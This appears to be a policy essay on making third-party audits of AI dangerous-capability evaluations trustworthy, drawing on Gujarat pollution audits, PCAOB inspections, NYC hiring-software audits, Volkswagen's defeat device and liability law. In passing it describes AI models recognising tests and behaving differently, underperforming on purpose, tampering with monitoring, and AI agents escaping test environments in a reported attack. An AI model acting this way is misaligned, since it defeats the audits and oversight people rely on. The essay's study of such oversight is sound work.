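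An auditor can also repeat the developer's evaluation. In the invented case, it would run the 40 tasks again and check whether the score is near 5%. A second auditor can then repeat the first one's work, so making up results is risky. However, an auditor that copies the developer's default settings will reproduce a score that is too low. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, which means somebody has to judge the auditor's elicitation too.

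A third kind of work is attacking the safeguards, for example by trying to get the public version of the model to help with a break-in despite its filters. Anyone can rerun a successful attack to confirm it, but a failed attack may only mean that the auditor didn't try hard enough.

Finally, an auditor can judge whether the framework is adequate: whether 25% is a sensible threshold, whether the 40 tasks represent a real attack, and whether stronger safeguards would be enough if the model passed the threshold. This probably matters most, because a company can follow a bad framework perfectly. It is also the hardest judgment to check, since rerunning a test can't settle it and honest experts will disagree.

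### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. On paper, the system had decent safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

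In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and found that the existing one produced largely false numbers. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some samples. For soot and dust, auditors reported 93% of plants as under the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. Independent engineers measuring the same pollutant at the same plants found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band.

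The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
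3. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms volunteering. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

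Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of the soot and dust readings still falling in the band just below the limit when the engineers' readings suggested that 14% should have. The plants also had good reason to care about honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

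Duflo and her coauthors introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other because, for example, a plant could secretly pay the auditor if there were no back-checks.

Some invented figures show how a regulator's back-checks could keep an AI auditor thorough. Suppose a shallow audit saves the auditor $600,000. A thorough audit has a 30% chance of finding something embarrassing, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that the developer switches auditors and the auditor loses $3 million in future profit. A shallow audit is then worth $600,000 + 0.3 × 0.5 × $3 million = $1.05 million to the auditor. The regulator back-checks 20% of audits and can prove shallow work in 60% of the shallow ones it checks, in which case the auditor loses its licence. An auditor with four such clients has a 12% chance of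 losing $12 million, an expected loss of $1.44 million. This is more than it gains from the shallow audit, so it does the work properly.

An auditor with only one client has $3 million to lose if a back-check exposes a shallow audit. Its expected loss is $360,000, less than it would gain by doing one, so it does. Doubling the rate of back-checks raises the expected loss to $720,000, which is still less than the gain. But if the regulator also assigns the auditors, the developer can't drop one for reporting bad news. The gain from a shallow audit then falls to $600,000, and even the one-client auditor does better by working properly.

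The Gujarat result carries over better to some AI evaluations than to others. Engineers there could check an auditor's readings with the same instruments at the same chimney, and a second AI evaluator can similarly repeat a hacking test if the first one recorded its setup. A judgment that a framework is adequate can't be checked this way. A regulator could ask a second expert, but a disagreement wouldn't show that the first one had been careless.

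### Inspecting the auditors of American companies

The United States has tried to solve the same problem in finance by inspecting the auditors. Companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside firm audit their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put those firms under a nonprofit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years.

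Its inspectors read the auditor's files and ask whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If they find a serious gap, they list the audit in Part I.A of a public report. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
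|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deficiency rates are higher elsewhere. Inspectors found deficiencies in 39% of all the audits they reviewed in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

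These percentages measure how well auditors supported their opinions in the parts of the audits that inspectors chose to read. A deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they were, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public statements but no direct access to its books. Similarly, METR could find weak evidence in Anthropic's report and still agree that the risk was low.

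The percentages are also not estimates for all audits. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows that inspectors picked 48 of Deloitte's 64 audits because they looked risky and 12 at random, while a special team chose the other four. All the deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risky group, so inspectors found nothing seriously wrong in the 24 audits chosen at random over those two years. With a sample that small, the true deficiency rate could still be as high as about 12%. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, because it changes what it looks at.

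Even so, the inspections show that a regulator can sometimes judge from an audit's records whether the auditor did enough work. In one of Deloitte's deficient audits, of a consumer goods company, inspectors found that the firm had tested too small a sample of revenue at one business unit and had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the company's revenue. An AI regulator would want to be able to make the same kind of finding about an evaluation that gave a model only one try per task. The PCAOB's inspectors can do so because written auditing standards, including one on sampling, set out what an auditor must do, but AI evaluators have no standards as settled as these.

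It is unclear how much of the improvement in 2025 is real. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, gives reasons for doubt in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Continuing the earlier trend would have given the Big Four a rate of 14% to 17%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB dated all four firms' previous reports the same day but spread the new ones over nine weeks. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but he admits this is speculation. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

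Outsiders can't tell whether a low deficiency rate reflects good audits or weak inspections, because the law keeps the exchanges between the firms and the PCAOB secret. Like other null results, a low rate is good evidence only if the inspectors looked hard for problems. Fairly low rates are not new, though. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) reports that the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023 before it fell. Kramer suggests that Congress should inspect the inspectors, but whoever does so would also need a reason to be diligent.

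### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of AI since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or screen applicants for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the software. Auditors report an impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

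In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues say that outsiders cannot know whether most employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover software only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test. Two employers could use identical software but have different duties because they weigh its score differently. An employer without a posted audit may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish.

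The last possibility is plausible. An employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad ratio could invite a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suspect the employers' discretion helps explain this.

The city's enforcement agency also mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law. Among 32 companies, the agency had found one potential violation and the Comptroller's team found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, a compliance blog. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the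 law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and the agency's compliance reviews inaccurate. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers employers that did comply. The team, which includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit it could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law allows test data when there is too little real data, but random numbers can't show whether real software treats people differently.

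In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% under a milder assumption. One auditor issued verdicts of "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of these faults to breaches of the law. Most of the auditors did roughly what the rules required, which was little. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city left the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

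An AI evaluation law could fairly easily avoid the worst problems with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Laws such as New York State's RAISE Act apply above a set amount of training computation, which is harder for a developer to dispute than whether a tool meets the city's "substantially assist" standard. A public register would also help, because the city has none and Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours searching websites for audits. Limiting the freedom that the city gave auditors would be harder, since a detailed list of methods would soon be out of date.

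### Levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues try to address this by requiring auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts and how much the auditor can see. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts several versions of a model with filters on or off, and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
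| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, and staff interviews | Sloppy testing; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
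| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper said that only the lowest level of auditing was achievable immediately. It expected the second by mid-2026, given some investment, and said the third and fourth might be possible in 2027. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

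In the invented case, a level 1 auditor might well miss the afternoon test's faults. It would take most of the company's statements on trust and could easily report, truthfully, that it had found no evidence of serious help to attackers. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read some of the logs, where it would see that each task was tried only once. That audit costs about $1 million, far less than the $16 million the company gained by testing shallowly.

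Auditors at either level could be right about the model they examine but wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem portfolio blindness, where the auditor examines the well-behaved product on sale and never sees a riskier model that staff use internally. They therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

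The levels don't guarantee diligence, because they mostly describe what the auditor receives, and an auditor can use months of access badly. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At level 3, an oversight body would read the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself, and the audited company could no longer pay for the audit.

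Some of the people who wrote the proposal would benefit from it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions (a product certifier) and the AI Underwriting Company (which works on AI certification and insurance). This is a reason to be careful with their view of how much auditing the world needs. Their list of what each level of audit would miss is more convincing, because it makes the cheaper audits harder to sell.

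### The White House Accord

The largest American developers have promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review, each company is to have four layers of oversight, consisting of internal controls over what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives the results.

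The Accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency in charge. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The White House AI deal does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how the auditor should test, and it does not require companies to publish the results. An auditor could have helped design the controls that it then approves. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigor. She is right about the text, though Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

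CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on December 3, 2026, and set dates. By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance.

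The companies will hire the auditors up to a month before the standards exist, which is a bit odd. An auditor could use that time to help write sensible standards, but it would then be partly checking its own work. The January standards also cover the companies' controls, not the auditors, so on December 31 a company will be able to show little more than that it has hired an auditor.

Of the four jobs, the Accord mainly calls for reviewing whether controls work as the company intended. Good auditors would probably attack the safeguards as part of that review. The Accord doesn't require them to repeat the developer's dangerous-capability tests or judge whether its thresholds are sensible, so an auditor could approve the hypothetical developer's controls without running the 40 tasks.

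The Accord could still become binding. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that a federal task force Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. The Gujarat experiment suggests that if Congress writes the four layers into law, the wording on who selects, pays and checks the auditor will matter more than the duty to have one.

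### Secrecy, skill and money

Developers have a serious objection to giving auditors access because every additional outsider is another way for secrets to leak. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor that works for several rivals could also accidentally pass ideas between them. Other industries handle similar risks with monitored laptops, work on the company's premises, and small teams that sign strict confidentiality agreements. The software group OpenMined has also tried sealed hardware with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

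The risk of leaks is a weaker objection to outside access for some jobs than for others. A compliance reviewer needs logs and interviews, and can read the logs in the developer's office. Someone repeating the hacking test needs to prompt the helpful-only model but doesn't need a copy of it. A leak would do the most damage if the auditor had full access to the weights, but only the higher levels of assurance require that access. When auditors work on the developer's premises, however, the company may be able to watch their tests.

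The shortage of qualified people is probably harder to solve. Gujarat's regulator had 42 audit firms available in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organizations can test the most advanced models well. Many of their staff have worked for developers, and longer waiting periods for moving between developers and auditors would shrink the pool further. Training new auditors quickly may not fix this. Firms below the Big Four do much worse in the PCAOB's inspections. The board cautions against comparing firms, but differences as large as 8% against 33% are hard to explain by its choice of files alone.

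Desai thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. The American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company recently announced a joint product along these lines, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. She also worries that auditing will become too expensive for small developers. A law could avoid most of this problem by exempting them, as New York and California exempt them from their heaviest duties.

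Funding looks like the easiest of these problems to solve on paper. Suppose the six companies in the Accord each release four major models a year, and each model gets a level 2 audit at $1 million. The audits would cost $24 million, and repeating a fifth of them as back-checks would add about $5 million, for a total of $29 million. If the government collected this as a levy and assigned the auditors itself, each company would pay just under $5 million a year. The developer in the invented case lost $100 million from a single finding that its model was dangerous, so the fee would hardly affect its plans. It would be more likely to object to losing the choice of auditor.

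A levy would not make auditors fully independent. Even METR, which takes no payment for its reviews, depends on developers for access, and a company that disliked a review could offer less next time. A developer that has to accept an assigned auditor could also answer the auditor's questions slowly or hand over the model only a few days before release. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor's published opinion counts it against a company if the company withholds evidence without a good reason.

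## Ways to enforce quality without watching the work

Officials who regulate drugs, cars and banks also see most of a company's testing after it is over. They make companies keep records that are hard to fake, re-test products without notice, compare forecasts with what happened, punish lies and carelessness, or withhold approval until a company has proved its case. They rarely try to judge directly how hard the testers worked. Each of these methods would catch some of the faults in the hypothetical developer's afternoon test.

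### Required records and inspection

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. Makers of pesticides, drugs and food additives paid it to test their products on animals, then sent its reports to the government. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of its long-term rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen, and inspectors visited the laboratory. A faulty watering system had soaked one animal room, and many rats had died there. Technicians had replaced dead animals without recording it and had left others until they were too badly decomposed to examine. Auditors later checked 867 of the laboratory's studies and found 618 invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud.

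The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978. A laboratory must write a protocol before a study begins and make one named person responsible for the whole study. Technicians must record data promptly in ink, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. An independent quality assurance unit must inspect the work while it is under way. The FDA can inspect too, and it won't consider a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection, so drug companies that need approval have a good reason to use laboratories that allow it.

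By policy, the FDA normally asks only for proof that the quality assurance unit carried out inspections, not for what it found. The agency reasoned that the unit would criticize less frankly if officials were going to read everything it wrote.

An AI developer could follow similar rules fairly cheaply, because its software writes most of the record. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wanted the transcripts for investigating accidents, but a law could require the same storage for every run of a dangerous-capability test, including runs that the testers abandon. If a developer ran its hacking test ten times and reported only the lowest score, an inspector could then find the other nine runs in storage.

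Good records don't make up for a badly designed study. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), Myers and colleagues complained that regulators had relied on industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, partly because the laboratories had followed the FDA's rules. The studies found no harm at low doses, but one of them had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to estrogen, which bisphenol A mimics. The toxicologist who led the studies defended their design. If the critics were right, the test had very low sensitivity even though the laboratory kept excellent records.

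Required records and inspection would mostly settle whether an AI evaluation is authentic and show many signs of the effort behind it, but they would do little to establish whether the conclusions drawn from it are sound.

### Re-testing without notice

American regulators approve new car models based largely on tests that manufacturers run themselves, on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments. The group expected clean results. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed near it.

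After the road study, which cost less than $100,000, California's regulators began testing the cars themselves. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the cars still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators withheld approval of its 2016 diesel models. Its software used steering, speed and other signals to recognize when a car was being tested in a laboratory, and fully turned on the pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

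The engineers found the problem by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not recognize as a test. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, because the laboratory numbers were genuine.

An AI model may behave differently in a test without any engineer intending it. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set a level at which this should block further work. An outsider who wants to see ordinary behavior has to make the test look like ordinary use, which is easiest after release. Suppose the hypothetical developer reports that its filters stop 99% of requests for help with break-ins. A regulator could open ordinary customer accounts, send 300 such requests, and expect about three to get through. If the 99% figure were right, 12 or more would get through by chance less than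 one time in 10,000.

The developer could argue that the regulator's requests were harder than its own, so both sets would have to cover the same kinds of request. The EU faced a similar problem with car emissions. From September 2017 it required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, but at first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for instrument error and variation in driving.

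Secret customers can't test the version of the model that doesn't refuse, because the developer never sells it. To test that version, the regulator needs powers like the Commission's, and the developer will know an inspection is coming. Short notice still helps, because it leaves the developer less time to train the model to fail particular tasks.

Unannounced re-testing is good at catching a tested model that differs from the one on sale. It shows whether the developer tried hard enough only if the re-testers try harder. It is better at checking whether test results predict real-world behavior for safeguards than for dangerous abilities. Road measurements of car emissions captured the pollution that people actually breathe, but the equivalent measurement of hacking ability would be a real attack.

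### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Banks must hold capital in case borrowers don't repay. Under the simpler of two international approaches, the regulator sets how much capital each type of loan needs. Under the other, the bank uses its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate means less capital. The bank therefore gains from a low estimate, much as an AI developer gains from a null result on its own evaluation.

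Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and banks moved their loans to it in stages. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig) compares loans that had already moved with loans that had not. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the lending staff knew about the risk that the reports left out.

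An AI regulator could look for the same kind of mismatch. If a developer's sales staff promise customers that a model finds serious software flaws, while its safety report describes weak hacking skills, the regulator has good reason to examine the test.

Supervisors check banks' trading models more directly. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times in a 250-day year. Up to four excesses in a year leave its capital requirement unchanged, while five or more usually raise it. A correct model reaches five by bad luck in about 11% of years. A model whose losses exceed the forecast on three days in a hundred reaches five in about 87% of years.

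Supervisors can check a bank's risk model against its trading results because they get 250 daily outcomes a year. AI catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe, when the real chance is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher one, so such a record would give a regulator almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Only a catastrophe would quickly give strong evidence that the developer's estimate was too low. Ruling out a 1 in 100 risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without one, and developers replace their models within months.

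The method works much better for more frequent harms. If a developer forecasts that 0.1% of harmful requests will get past its filters and the true figure is 1%, a sample of 3,000 harmful requests should contain about 30 that get through instead of three. Regulators could also compare forecasts with counts of fraud, small break-ins and escapes from test environments. These comparisons give some evidence of whether a company's forecasts are generally honest, though a company can forecast small incidents well and still misjudge a rare attack.

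A null result is, in a sense, a forecast that outsiders won't later find the ability either. Testing that forecast is one of the few ways to judge a developer's effort from results. Each year, a regulator could pick 20 tasks that each developer's model had failed and pay specialists to try again, using only methods that were public when the developer tested. If the specialists got one company's model to do 12 of its 20 tasks and another's to do two, the regulator would have decent evidence about which company had tried harder.

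### False statements, insiders and negligence

Under a law against false statements, the enforcer only has to show that the developer said something untrue and, usually, that it knew this. Nobody has to judge how good the test was. EU and New York law already punish various kinds of false or misleading answers, so such laws protect authenticity fairly well. They cover effort only if the developer has to make specific statements, such as how many tries it gave the model at each task.

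Colleagues of the people who run an evaluation are the most likely to know if it was done carelessly. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. A careless test may not qualify as either, because nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous, and a vague safety framework is hard to breach. Legislators could close this gap by also protecting people who report that a published safety claim is misleading.

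Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. The same share of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Ten percent of a $600 million EU fine would be $60 million, enough to make a company worry that any employee might report it, though rewards that large would also attract weak complaints.

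Firing insiders can discourage others from speaking up, even when the law promises to protect them. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. Even if the company was right, other staff will probably be more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

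Negligence law applies after someone has suffered harm. The injured party must show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. American courts can find that a company failed to take reasonable care even if its industry has no settled standard. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held a tug company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners did not supply radios.

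The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier invented example, thorough testing costs the developer $16 million, including the expected cost of delay, and prevents an expected $700 million of damage to the public. By Hand's test, a developer that runs only the afternoon evaluation is clearly negligent.

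The victim must also prove causation by showing that a better test would probably have found the hazard. If the afternoon test has a sensitivity of 0.2, the six-week test 0.9, and the six-week test catches everything the afternoon test does, then the six-week test would have caught about 88% of the hazards that the afternoon test missed (0.7 ÷ 0.8). This is well above the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the developer's own test had a sensitivity of 0.85, the figure drops to one in three (0.05 ÷ 0.15), and the claim should fail. Negligence law therefore punishes bad work more reliably than mediocre work. But victims can sue only after the attack, the attacker's own crime complicates the claim, and the company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

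### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, making claims that no court has tested. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a poorly secured environment. His office says hundreds of AI agents carried out the attack over more than two days and that it was one of at least 80 such incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

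California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the news reports mention no negligence claim. These claims probably suit the state better than negligence, since the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and the state doesn't have to compare OpenAI's testing with a competent tester's. California wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and to take any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Florida did plead negligence, along with strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, when it sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and it wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

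OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major labs have found. He said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen emails and other messages. Both accounts can be partly true, because a company can publish a lot and still withhold the records that an enforcer asked for.

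The suit challenges how OpenAI contained its tests and does not claim that they failed to reveal what the models could do. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full risk, as careful testers should. A company could respond to a suit like this by building stronger isolation or by testing less aggressively, which is cheaper. A court that wants stronger isolation should make clear that the fault lay in the containment.

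In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2020) found a broader version of this problem in corporate compliance, which they call the compliance trap. A company that looks for faults in its own compliance program creates records that regulators, plaintiffs and journalists can use against it, so it may rationally avoid looking. Almost all the Fortune 100 companies in their study publicly described extensive compliance programs, but few disclosed any systematic effort to find out whether the programs worked. Garrett and Mitchell would make companies report how they test their programs, keep the resulting data privileged, and bar lawyers from using the required reports in lawsuits.

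Shielding all of an AI company's evaluation records from courts would remove evidence that plaintiffs need to prove negligence. A narrower rule might protect records of dangerous abilities that the company found and acted on, but let courts see records of hazards it ignored. Watchdog groups distrust even limited protections because companies may use them to hide wrongdoing.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants liability to stay as it is and does not think complying with an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits. But he says liability alone cannot ensure safety, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

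### Making the developer prove its case

Under the laws described so far, the enforcer has to show that the evaluation was bad. American drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Since 1962, drugmakers have had to supply substantial evidence that a drug works before they can sell it, so a drug with a weak trial stays off the market. An AI law could likewise treat a new model as dangerous, and impose the safeguards and delays that follow, until its developer shows otherwise.

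In the invented case, the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before testing. A null result lowers that to 26% after the afternoon test and to 4% after the six-week test. If the regulator clears a model only when the remaining chance is below 5%, a null result from the afternoon test isn't enough. The developer then wants to convince people that its test was sensitive, so it will volunteer the logs and expert reviews that an enforcer would otherwise struggle to get.

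The usual document for this is a safety case, like the one Google DeepMind wrote about scheming. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. For the hacking test, the main claim might be that the model gives attackers no serious help. That would rest on smaller claims, any of which a reviewer can challenge: that the 40 tasks cover steps an attacker can't avoid, that the testers tried at least as hard as a well-funded criminal would, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

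OpenAI has adopted the idea for its own work. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complications. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* from the Russian outlet The Insider.

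But OpenAI's own bodies give the approval. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company prove it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek) reports that they left open how this would be enforced and what governments would do. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them, so a company could misjudge or understate how close it was to an agreed level.

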